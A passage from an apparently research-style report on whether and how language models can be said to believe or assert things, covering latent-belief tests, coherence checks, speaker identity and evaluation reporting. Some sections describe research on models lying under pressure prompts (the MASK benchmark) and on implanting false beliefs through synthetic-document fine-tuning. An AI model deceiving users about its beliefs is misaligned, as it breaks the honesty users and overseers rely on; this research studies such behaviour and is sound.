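The framings are equivalent for anyone who maximises the average outcome. If the probability of disease is z and the gain is r points, accepting the bet yields rz − (1 − z) points on average, which is positive when z is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, this threshold is 20%. The other prompts used gains of 2, 9 and 19 points, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 10% and 5%.

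### From latent belief to output

The latent belief for a case is a number z between 0 and 1 that nobody observes directly. Smolin and Wilder assume that the 16 outputs are independent once z is fixed. Under this assumption, anything that makes the outputs agree must act through z.

They model the probability that the model states as a random draw centred on z:

$$a_{\text{prob}} \sim \text{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big)$$

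The Beta distribution covers the numbers from 0 to 1, and here its average is z. The larger φ is, the closer the stated numbers stay to z. For example, if z is 0.30 and φ is 20, the stated numbers have a standard deviation of 0.10.

For decision j, the log-odds of acting rise in a straight line with the log-odds of z:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0\mid z)} = \alpha_j+\beta_j\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j>0$$

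Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The model is equally likely to act or not when the right-hand side is 0, and the value of z at that point is its *decision threshold* for that prompt. A large β_j means the model nearly always acts above the threshold and hardly ever below it. With a threshold of 20% and β_j = 3, a model would act 8% of the time when z is 0.1 and 95% of the time when z is 0.4. With β_j = 0.5, it would act 40% and 62% of the time. A similar formula covers the two questions with five ordered options.

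The formulas must be this simple for the test to be meaningful, because a single number could encode any behaviour if the rules connecting it to the outputs were complicated enough.

Smolin and Wilder estimated φ, the α's, the β's and the overall distribution of z from about two-thirds of the cases, separately for each model and domain. They then turned to cases that they had kept back. For each one, they showed their software some of the outputs and withheld the rest. The software inferred z from the outputs it had,

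$$P(z\mid \text{seen outputs}) \;\propto\; P(z)\prod_{k\ \text{seen}}\Pr(a_k\mid z)$$

and predicted each withheld decision by averaging over the likely values of z:

$$\Pr(a_j=1\mid\text{seen outputs})=\int_0^1 \Pr(a_j=1\mid z)\,P(z\mid\text{seen outputs})\,dz$$

Suppose a model puts a patient's risk at 15%, picks the range from 13% to 30% and calls the disease "somewhat unlikely". The software will infer that z is near 0.15. If the model follows its instructions, the software should predict that the model will screen at thresholds of 5% and 10% but not at 33.3%.

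### How well one number predicts the rest

Smolin and Wilder predicted the 13 decisions from the three probability reports, and the reports from the decisions. They scored the predictions with the *concordance index*, which is the share of pairs of differing outputs that the predictions put in the right order. It extends the AUROC to outputs with more than two values. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their outputs. Less capable models scored much lower, and their decisions followed the latent belief only loosely.

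They also tested two more complicated accounts. One gave each case two latent numbers instead of one, and the other let the log-odds of acting follow a flexible rising curve instead of a straight line. Neither brought a detectable improvement.

In a harder test, the software had to predict answers to a framing it had never seen, such as bets, after learning only from thresholds and costs. In another, it learned from two domains and predicted decisions in the third. For these tests, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for all the framings and supplied the threshold τ_j that each prompt implied:

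$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)}{\Pr(a_j=0\mid z)} = \alpha+\beta\left[\ln\frac{z}{1-z}-\ln\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right]$$

Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, with AUROCs close to 1, even when both the framing and the domain were new. Predictions for weaker models became considerably less accurate.

These results are also relevant to the difference between belief and acceptance. The cost prompts change the stakes but not the evidence. One number per case predicted a capable model's decisions well across these prompts, which suggests that the stakes changed only how much probability the model required before acting. If the stakes had changed what the model considered likely, one number per case should have predicted its decisions poorly.

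Weaker models often required a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to act when given an equivalent threshold. This could reflect caution about betting rather than incoherent beliefs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models may have degrees of belief that aren't on a consistent numerical scale. The strongest models showed hardly any of these framing effects and came closest to following the thresholds in their instructions.

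Someone testing a capable model may not need all 16 prompts. For the best models, the single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs combined, measured by how far concordance exceeded the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, if the other outputs together had a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would have more than 0.86. For weak models, the stated probability was a much poorer substitute for the other outputs.

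### What the predictions leave open

The prompts told the models to reason before answering, so a capable model may have estimated a probability in its reasoning each time and then applied the rule in the prompt. This would make its decisions less surprising, though the estimates would still have to be similar across 16 prompts. Each prompt also contained the same patient profile or transcript, so a model could produce these results by working out the risk afresh each time, without a stored belief that persists between conversations. The models' estimates also varied with the reasoning they wrote, which makes it harder to identify what holds the belief.

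A high score doesn't require the beliefs to be true. A language model that consistently overestimated the risk of kidney disease in young people could fit the latent-belief model perfectly, although it would do badly on Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard.

All the unknowns had two possible answers, and no decision depended on another. The study doesn't cover open-ended questions, such as why Troy fell, or plans that take many steps. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist would find that harder to deny, at least for the most capable models and the kind of question tested.

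Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if software could read all 16 outputs. This left more than 95% of the cases for most combinations of model and domain, but 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Asking without pressure

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a simpler rule to decide what a model believes. They had to establish the belief first because they wanted to measure lying, which they define as making a statement that contradicts one's belief in order to make someone else accept the statement.

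Their test has about 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to state something false. Separately, the researchers ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no facts, they add two indirect questions about related details. Another language model then records which answer each reply gives. If the tested model doesn't know, or its unpressured answers conflict, the researchers record it as having no belief, so its reply under pressure can't count as a lie.

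The rule that all five answers must agree is strict for a model that is fairly consistent. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being "yes", all five would agree only 59% of the time. The rest of the time, the researchers would record no belief. A model that answered "yes" or "no" at random would still give five matching answers about 6% of the time. The label "no belief" also covers ignorance and inconsistency, which a reader might want to distinguish.

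For numerical facts, the rule relies only on the three repetitions, so it can't distinguish a belief from a memorized reply. For yes-or-no facts, the indirect questions provide better evidence, though two of them leave much less to predict than Smolin and Wilder's 16 outputs.

The rule also assumes that a model reveals its belief when asked without pressure. But a neutral question is also a context, and the model may give it a standard reply learned in post-training. If the model's beliefs are fragmented, the neutral answer may express only one of them, and that one may be no more the model's real belief than the others.

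Another assumption is that the pressure changes only what the model states and not what it believes. In the Trojan War table, if the user's insistence lowered the model's estimate, the answers that changed from "yes" may have been sincere. To guard against this, Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that presented new evidence or asked about matters of opinion.

As a check, Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's pressured replies with a question designed to remove the pressure, and asked whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with their labels 83.6% of the time. This gives the labels some support, but both the check and the labels assume that a model is candid once the pressure is gone.

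### Probabilities that don't fit together

Smolin and Wilder's model has a separate latent belief for each case. It tests whether a language model's answers about one patient agree with each other, but not whether its beliefs about different claims are consistent with each other. A language model whose probabilities for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1 could still rank every patient in the correct order and act accordingly.

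*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that models often broke three rules of probability when asked for the probabilities in separate conversations. The probabilities of all the possibilities should add up to 1, a claim should be no more probable than anything it implies, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. Stronger models mostly obeyed these rules within a single conversation, possibly because the earlier figures were in the context and the model could make the later ones fit. Consistency within a conversation is therefore better evidence that a model can do the arithmetic than that it had coherent beliefs when the conversation began.

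*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models bet in the direction of their stated beliefs. Smolin and Wilder cite this paper and *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) as reasons to doubt that models are coherent, but point out that people have the same failings. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise require only that beliefs be coherent enough for the concept of belief to be useful.

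Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's decisions contain relevant information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model estimates a 20% risk of heart disease for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses the disease in some of them. If the estimate reflects everything the model can tell about their risk, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely than the others to have the disease. If they are more likely to have it, the diagnoses contain information that the 20% estimate leaves out.

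They ran the test on four medical tasks with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Models stated their probabilities and made their decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though mostly by small amounts. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the other three. For two of those three, the true average reduction could be zero.

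Some of this may be noise in the stated probabilities. If a model's stated number varies randomly around a steady latent belief, its decision will contain extra information about that belief beyond the stated number, and the test will fail even though one belief explains both outputs. Smolin and Wilder ran a similar test using the inferred latent belief instead of a stated number, and found little extra information in capable models' decisions.

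Yamin and colleagues also checked whether decisions moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama 4 Scout's decisions about children with fever. In the other six, the results were compatible with weaker versions of the rule. Passing both tests would show only that the model behaves like some roughly rational agent with the stated belief. A sophisticated enough agent could pass them while misreporting its beliefs.

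A further test used the law of iterated expectation. If 30% of patients smoke, and the risk of a disease is 20% for smokers and 10% for everyone else, the overall risk must be

$$0.3\times 0.20+0.7\times 0.10 = 0.13$$

A model that gives these three figures and then puts the overall risk at 18% is inconsistent. The models were typically much less consistent than a simple statistical program trained on the true rates. No model was always the best, and models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

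A tester can therefore have good grounds for reporting that a capable model treats one patient as more likely to be ill than another, but much weaker grounds for calculating new probabilities from the model's stated figures. If the model puts one risk at 20% and another at 10%, it may not give the combined risk that follows from them.

### Putting a belief in

In all these tests, nobody knows beforehand what the model believes. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a belief into a model and then checking how widely it affects the model's answers to other questions.

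*Believe It or Not* (2025) studies synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers train a model on machine-written documents that treat a false claim as true. The training worked much better when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly. Realism mattered much less, even though some of the original documents contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Replacing invented institutions with well-known ones, or removing all signs of authority, also made little difference. People usually give more weight to a credible source, so a belief from this training may not be a response to evidence in the way Friedman and Duede require.

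An implanted belief can also be shallow. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to treat whatever facts appear in a special part of its prompt as true. This worked better than putting the facts in an ordinary prompt, but the beliefs gave way when users pushed back over several turns. Beliefs from synthetic documents held up better. Two models may therefore give the same answer to a direct question but differ in how firmly they hold to it.

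Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested how far a belief spreads beyond the kind of text the model learned it from. They relied on a theory from cognitive therapy that people's core beliefs about themselves affect how they react, what they notice, how they explain events and whether they keep trying. They used three such beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites.

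For each belief, the researchers trained ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions rarely named the belief. They then gave the models a questionnaire about other topics, including coping, memory and explanations of events. Each question had six possible replies, one for each belief, and the researchers recorded which reply the model assigned the highest probability.

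Training raised the share of replies that matched the implanted belief from about 17%, the level expected by chance, to between 31% and 41%. A general shift toward a positive or negative tone explained only part of the increase. Among replies with the same tone as the implanted belief, 46% to 52% matched it, compared with 33% expected by chance. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't produce this effect.

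The training included no factual questions, yet it affected how the models answered them. On questions that both versions of a model could answer correctly, the version trained to be incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the version trained to be capable. When Wu and colleagues removed that option, the two versions got equally many questions right. The researchers had predicted the effect, and it appeared in all five sets of models they tested.

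Other predictions were less successful. Models trained to be unlovable showed no clear pattern in their behaviour, and measures such as confidence changed with the tone of the training rather than the particular belief. Judgements about other people changed about as much as judgements about the self, so "I am incapable" may be too narrow a description of what the models learned.

Wu and colleagues also report a result that weakens the case for a belief. To correct for how probable each reply is in any situation, they subtracted its score after a neutral opening. The shift in Llama 3.1 8B then fell from about 22 percentage points to 6 and was no longer specific to the implanted belief. Much of the change in that model's questionnaire answers may have been a general preference for certain replies. Such a preference doesn't explain the extra "I don't know" answers as easily. The researchers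 didn't test whether contrary evidence would change the implanted beliefs.

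## Who, if anyone, is doing the asserting or believing?

When a capable model's answers to 16 questions about a patient fit a single degree of belief, it is unclear what holds that belief. Attributing a belief or an assertion to the model is difficult because a popular model takes part in many conversations at once, and its outputs in one may contradict its outputs in another. Some philosophers also doubt that a chatbot's answer is an assertion at all, or even that it means anything.

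### Are the outputs assertions?

A student who reads a sentence aloud from a worksheet doesn't assert it, because she isn't vouching for it. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. They include sanctions because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms.

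In their view, the outputs of a model that has only been pre-trained have no descriptive function. Fine-tuning the model to be correct, or to keep to the documents it receives, may give its outputs that function. But even a fine-tuned model doesn't assert anything, because nobody can sanction it.

If assertion requires that a speaker can be sanctioned for false claims, whether a chatbot asserts anything depends largely on what counts as a sanction. Users correct chatbots, give their answers low ratings and stop using them, and developers can train on those ratings. But a low rating affects at most a later version of the model, usually after the conversation containing the false claim has ended. Anyone who calls this a sanction has to decide whether it falls on the model or on the conversation, so whether there is an assertion depends partly on what we take the speaker to be. Leighton, in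 *Do LLMs Speak?*, observes that theories built around human speakers often seem a poor fit for systems that produce fluent text without a human speaker's mental make-up.

In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models grasp a related norm, that people who assert something represent themselves as believing it. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, a puzzle known as Moore's paradox. Nearly all of the 12 models judged such sentences better than contradictions but worse than ordinary sentences, as people do. With reasoning turned on, the models accepted the odd sentences 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was merely reading the first half from a worksheet, compared with a rise of 6 points for ordinary sentences.

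But the models' judgements were inconsistent. The situations in which they judged that a speaker could say the sentence differed from those they inferred when told that she had said it. Many of their reasoning traces mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. Even a model with perfect judgement here could fail Butlin and Viebahn's test, because sanctions depend on what other agents can do to the speaker.

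If Butlin and Viebahn are right, "the model says p" can still report what the words describe, as we might report what a timetable says, but it can't report that the model vouched for p. Sometimes a person or company vouches for p instead, by means of an AI system, and Butlin and Viebahn call this a *proxy assertion*. If an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that her ticket is refundable, the airline may have asserted it. In that case the airline is the only speaker, and if the chatbot tells 46 passengers that this type of ticket is refundable and four that it isn't, the airline has contradicted itself.

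### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that these outputs have no literal meaning. In their view, words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models can't plausibly have those intentions.

In an example from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat and says "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket or baseball bat, as everyone else can see, and they assume she means the sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said is false. If so, her intention determined what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently. They extend the point to words that seem unambiguous. Any string of sounds could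 have had a different meaning under other conventions, they argue, and the speaker's intention settles which conventions apply.

One reply is that a speaker can borrow a meaning from other people. We can refer to Aristotle without having met him because our use of his name goes back through other speakers to him. Steffen Koch argues on these grounds that names in a model's outputs refer to the same things as they do in the language the model learned from. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, considers this strategy needlessly controversial. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that borrowing still relies on somebody's intention. If Sita merely repeats that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, the original speaker's intention determines which kind of bat she is reporting. It is hard to see which of the many earlier uses of "bat" a model would be repeating.

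There is also some evidence that models form something like intentions. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it." A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" appeared inside the network before Claude began the line, and it steered the words towards "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." But this is a plan to use a word, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye require an intention to mean one thing by it rather than another.

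A tester could look for evidence that an ambiguous output had a settled meaning. In the game of twenty questions, regenerating the last reply showed that no object had been chosen beforehand. Similarly, after an output about a bat, the tester could ask which kind it was and regenerate the answer many times. Mixed answers would suggest that nothing had settled the meaning. If the answers all matched, something had settled it, though perhaps only because the surrounding text made one kind of bat more likely.

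If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we can quote a model's words but can't report what it said. "The model wrote 'There was a war at Troy'" would be true, but "the model wrote that there was a war at Troy" would not. Content classes would then group outputs by what readers take them to mean, though the counts could stay the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from these outputs.

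### Chatbots as make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but argues that they are meaningful in a game of make-believe. The chatbot is a fictional character in this game, and the text on the screen is a prop, like a stage dagger that an audience imagines to be real.

People can use make-believe to learn about the real world. If someone says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. In the same way, a user who asks the digital assistant Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou without believing that anyone has told them so. Mallory also discusses ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. Its creator thought people who became attached to it were deluded. Mallory defends a secretary who, in the 1960s, asked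 for privacy while she talked to it, and suggests that the secretary could have imagined a therapist while knowing there wasn't one.

In Mallory's account, "the model says p" is true within a make-believe, just as "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true within a story. The chatbot program is a prop in that make-believe. A frequency report needs less pretence, because how often the program produces the word "yes" is a fact about the program itself. Mallory compares chatbots to scientific instruments, and anyone who reads an instrument should want to know how much its readings vary. He applies the theory only to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, and allows that later systems may have intentions or follow conventions.

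### Candidates for the speaker

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term *quasi-belief* to set aside the question of whether models really have beliefs. A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Interpretationists think this is all there is to belief, but Chalmers doesn't take a side. We still have to decide which system has the quasi-belief.

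The *model* is a mathematical function, defined by an architecture and a set of weights. Beckmann and Butlin list Chalmers's three objections to treating it as the speaker. A function needn't be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation as the participants do, and when it does run, its behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one coherent set of beliefs. The last objection depends on the evidence and may hold for some topics but not others. It is much weaker when a claim appears in the model's outputs in every language and wording than when the claim disappears after a user objects.

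A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware that runs the model. Providers may process successive turns of one conversation in different cities, and one chip can handle several conversations at once. If each physical instance were a speaker, the number of speakers would depend on how a company distributes its computing work, which seems irrelevant to what anyone has said.

The usual alternative is an *instance*, which in this report means a model together with the text of one conversation, regardless of the hardware it runs on. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance. Chalmers prefers the conversation *thread*, which continues even if the product switches to another model partway through. He draws a parallel with the TV series *Severance*, whose characters have separate memories for work and for home.

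Beckmann and Butlin think such a switch brings in a new mind. If the switch happened after "His hunger", the new model would have to process the whole transcript again. It wouldn't inherit the plan to end with "rabbit", so it might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit" instead.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that any speaker lasts through a conversation. Each reply is a separate computation, possibly in a different data centre, and he argues that only the transcript connects them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more carries over. A model keeps the results of its internal processing of earlier tokens and uses them at each new one. At the 101st token of a text, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 of these links to earlier positions. A different server can recompute nearly identical results by running the same model on the transcript.

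In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) respond to Birch by locating the speaker outside the model. They argue that a character emerges in a conversation as the user and the model each try to predict the other. An interpretationist can count the character as having a mind if attributing beliefs to it is the best way to predict the conversation, even if several models take turns producing its words. Keeling and Street claim only that this is plausible, and don't argue for interpretationism. If they are right, the user who insisted that the Trojan War was pure legend helped form the character that then stopped saying "yes".

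### Characters across conversations

The same character might also appear in many conversations. Beckmann and Butlin define a *persona* as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character with fairly coherent beliefs and values. The main example is the helpful assistant that post-training is meant to produce. Another is "Aura", Chalmers's name for a character that sometimes appears in long conversations and claims to be conscious.

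Beckmann and Butlin report signs that personas correspond to something inside the network. In one study, researchers had three models answer questions in 275 roles, such as librarian and ghost. Accounting for 70% of the variation between roles took 4 dimensions of internal activity in one model, 8 in another and 19 in the third. The main dimension ran from assistant-like roles to fantastical ones.

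They also ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had turned into Aura. They left the text unchanged but edited the stored results of processing the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona. All ten answers to "who are you?" described a ghost in the machine before the edit and a language model after it. This is preliminary evidence, from one model, that a persona carries over from reply to reply through the stored results.

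Some of the cited studies suggest that a persona can affect belief as well as style. In one, the internal pattern that marked claims as true changed with the persona. In another, such patterns stayed largely intact when the model convincingly played a historical figure. A model playing a Victorian naturalist might therefore output claims that its internal activity marks as false, while a deeper change of persona might change which claims that activity marks as true.

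These findings lead Beckmann and Butlin to propose two further candidates. In the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of one instance during which a single persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to Aura contains two minds, one after the other. In the *model-persona* view, a mind consists of whatever mechanisms in a running model produce a given persona, so every appearance of the assistant belongs to the same mind. They consider these two views and the instance view serious candidates and don't choose among them.

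We can also recognise a character without deciding what it belongs to. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares judging a reply to be "so Claude" to recognising an unfamiliar guitar solo as typical of David Gilmour. The judgement doesn't identify who produced the text, because a human parody can sound like Claude, and Claude can sound like something else when instructed to. Loi says that blind tests would have to show whether people can recognise Claude's character once familiar phrases have been removed. If they can, "Claude says p" may sometimes mean only that p is the kind of thing Claude tends to output, without identifying a speaker.

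### One speaker or fifty?

Suppose a tester asks a model in 50 separate conversations whether the Trojan War happened, and 46 of the answers are "yes, in some form". Views differ on how many speakers gave those 50 answers.

| The speaker is | Speakers in the 50 conversations | The 46 matching answers are |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | One speaker repeating itself |
| A physical instance | However many machines took part | Some repetition and some agreement |
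| An instance or a thread | 50, if no conversation switches models | 46 speakers agreeing |
| A character formed with the user (Keeling and Street) | 50 | 46 speakers agreeing |
| An instance-persona | 50, or more if the persona changes | 46 speakers agreeing, with similar characters |
| A model-persona | 1, if the assistant persona stays active | One speaker repeating itself |

The choice also affects how we should describe the other four answers. If there is one speaker, it has contradicted itself or changed its mind, but if there are 50, four of them disagree with the rest and each may be consistent. "The model is inconsistent" is therefore a criticism of a speaker only if the model, or one of its personas, is the speaker. Either way, a user who receives one of the four answers has the same practical problem.

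### Branches from one line of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder's experiment shows how much instances of the same model can differ. They gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 a case, such as the transcript of a Werewolf game, and asked each model to reason about how likely it was that a certain player was a werewolf, without yet asking for a number. They sampled five pieces of reasoning per case, then continued each one five times, now asking for a probability. With 30 cases in each domain, this produced 750 probabilities per model and domain.

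Answers that followed the same opening tended to be closer together than answers that followed different ones. The intraclass correlation was typically around 0.5, so the opening explained about half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case. By the formula for repeated samples, the 25 answers to one case estimate the model's average about as well as 25/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about eight, independent answers would. At that correlation, answers continued from a single opening would never give a better estimate than two independent answers, no matter how many a tester sampled.

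Whether this is variation within a context or between contexts depends on what the tester counts as the context. If it is just the case and the question, all 25 answers come from the same context. But once the model has written an opening, that text is part of the input for everything that follows, and if the tester counts it too, there are five contexts, one for each opening.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 openings per case and asked all 16 earlier questions after each one. As before, they predicted the decisions from the probability reports and vice versa. Predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same opening. But answers after one opening still partly predicted answers after another.

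Smolin and Wilder conclude that instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs, but that it is sometimes useful to distinguish an instance's beliefs from the model's. Suppose five openings lead to average estimates of 10%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 60%. "The model puts the risk at 30%" is correct as an overall average, but none of the five openings leads to an average close to that. The opening also doesn't fully determine the answer, since half of the variation was among answers that shared an opening.

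The 0.5 is a share of the variation within each case, so it doesn't tell us whether the estimates were far apart or nearly the same. The instances may also have given similar estimates because they had all read the same transcript or patient profile. A different model might have reached similar estimates from the same text. Using one model's answers to predict another's would show how much of the similarity comes from sharing a set of weights.

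### Is a model like a group?

If every conversation has its own speaker, "the model believes p" resembles "the committee believes p". On the *summative* view of group belief, a group believes p if all or most of its members do. This account is the easiest to apply to these speakers, since a tester can sample conversations and count how many speakers assert p.

But unlike a committee, the set of instances has no definite membership, because every new conversation adds one, including those the tester starts. What most instances believe also depends on what users type. If most people who asked about Troy began by insisting that the war was a legend, most instances might deny that it happened, even if nearly all the instances whose users hadn't said this affirmed it.

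The philosopher Margaret Gilbert rejects the summative view. She imagines a college whose food committee and library committee have the same members, most of whom think that students eat too much starch. The food committee may believe this while the library committee has no opinion. In her account, a group believes p when its members are jointly committed to believing p as a body. The others are then entitled to rebuke a member who denies p without making clear that she is speaking only for herself.

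Instances in separate conversations can't form such a commitment, because they don't exchange messages and can't rebuke one another for giving different answers. Training may lead them all to give the same answer, but they haven't agreed on it with one another. Instances that work together and exchange messages come closer to fitting Gilbert's account, though it is unclear whether they can commit themselves to anything.

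Jennifer Lackey objects that joint commitment doesn't distinguish what a group believes from what it merely says. The directors of a tobacco company may all believe that smoking is harmful but agree on the company position that it is safe. The company is then lying when it says smoking is safe, but if joint commitment were enough for belief, it would be sincere. Lackey holds that a group believes p only if a significant share of its operative members (roughly, those whose views determine what the group does) believe p and the bases of their beliefs don't seriously conflict when combined.

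To apply this second requirement, a tester would also check whether the reasons behind the answers conflict. Suppose 25 of the 46 "yes" answers rest on the claim that an army destroyed a certain layer of the ruins at Hisarlik, and the other 21 rest on the claim that an earthquake destroyed that layer and an army burned the next city on the site. All 46 affirm that there was a war, but because their reasons conflict, this would probably not be a group belief on Lackey's account. Such conflicts may be fairly common, since Madur found that models changed the ethical framework they cited more often than their verdict. The comparison with a group is imperfect because a model's stated reason may not be the real basis of its answer. It is also unclear which instances would be the operative members, since none of them has authority over the rest.

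The comparison with a group is most misleading when we treat agreement as evidence that p is true. If 46 of 50 historians agree on p after studying the evidence separately, their agreement is good evidence because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Instances of one model have the same weights, so they share whatever mistakes the model learned in training.

Suppose several instances of a model estimate a probability. Their estimates share an error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and each also has an independent error of the same size. A single estimate then has a total error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. Averaging 50 estimates reduces only the independent errors, leaving a total error of √(10² + 10²/50), or about 10.1 points. If 50 independent experts were each as inaccurate as a single instance, the error of their average would be 14/√50, or about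 2 points.

Asking several differently trained models can help, because they are less likely to share every mistake, but the models in Hardy and Kim's study still shared much of their error.

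## What should a report state, and how can it be tested?

A tester can report 50 answers in a way that other people can check, whether the answers come from one speaker or from 50. What they need to check it depends on the kind of report.

| Report | Evidence it needs | Details to disclose | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output report | One saved transcript | Model version, date, settings and full context | The claim isn't in the transcript, or appears there only as a quotation or part of a story |
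| Frequency report | Repeated samples from one context | The same, plus the number of samples, the rule for sorting them into content classes and the treatment of refusals | A recount gives different numbers, or a new batch gives a rate too different for chance to explain |
| Cross-context report | Samples from contexts that represent the stated range | The same for every context, plus the range, how the tester chose contexts from it, and the threshold | The answer misses the threshold in new contexts from the range |
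| Belief attribution | Answers to different questions that a single degree of belief predicts | The same, plus the answers that the belief should lead to | New answers or decisions that don't fit the belief |

The simplest way to test a frequency report is to repeat the sampling. Suppose a model answered "yes" in 46 of 50 samples. If a second batch from the same context gives 42, chance can easily explain the difference. If it gives 35, chance is a poor explanation, because a gap that large would arise only about 1% of the time if the model's rate of "yes" answers had stayed the same. Perhaps the company changed the model without changing its name, or the second tester used different settings. Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest keeping the original counts and regularly measuring how much new counts differ from them.

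Claims about what a model believes or wants need a different kind of test from reports of how often it gives an answer. Suppose a developer interviews a model 20 times about its preferences, and every time it says it would rather write poems than check invoices. This supports a frequency report about its interview answers. But "the model prefers writing poems" should also predict what it does elsewhere, such as which task it picks when a user offers it both. If it picked the invoices half the time, the frequency report would still be true, but there would be reason to doubt the claim about its preference.

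### Details that change the result

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to record the model version, the provider and all settings, and to keep full logs. The model's name alone isn't enough, because two providers may run the same model with materially different capabilities. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

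A report should state its rule for sorting outputs, because the rule can matter as much as the model and readers can't interpret the results without it. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked gemini-3.1-flash-lite to classify an imaginary borrower as a low, medium or high risk. The borrower spent 40% of their income on debts (€24,000 of €60,000 a year), which the prompt defined as medium risk. When one version of the prompt asked for the classification before the explanation, the model began some replies with "High risk", worked out the percentage, and then corrected the answer to "Medium risk". A tester who counts the first classification in each reply will mark some replies wrong, while one who counts the last will mark all 100 right.

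A report should also state how it counts refusals, because leaving them out of the total raises the share of "yes" answers. Giving separate counts of "yes", "no" and refusals avoids the problem.

### Choosing the range and the threshold beforehand

Deciding what to report after seeing the results is as risky as deciding how finely to divide the content classes after seeing them. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time in each of ten wordings, and the tester draws 20 samples from each. Each wording has a 21% chance of producing at least 18 "yes" answers, so there is about a 90% chance that at least one of the ten will. The tester could then report only that wording and claim a rate of at least 90%.

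Thresholds can be abused in the same way. In the Trojan War table, the four contexts without an objection had rates of 100%, 95%, 90% and 85%. A tester could take the lowest result as the threshold and report that "the model says yes at least 85% of the time in every context", as if the model had passed a test. A threshold for a cross-context report should specify how often the answer must occur within a context and in what share of contexts, such as "at least 80% of samples, in at least nine contexts out of ten".

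The tester should also choose the range of contexts before seeing the results. Some ordinary conversations about Troy will include users who object. If the tester set out to describe ordinary conversations, dropping the insistent user after seeing the 4 out of 20 would change what the report describes without telling the reader.

Researchers in many fields deal with this through *preregistration*, settling their methods and aims before they collect data. The International Network calls it best practice for AI evaluations too, and describes a version in which evaluators draft the results report before they start work on the model. A tester could write "The model said yes in at least 80% of samples in __ of 30 contexts" and fill in the blank later.

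### Trying a general claim on new contexts

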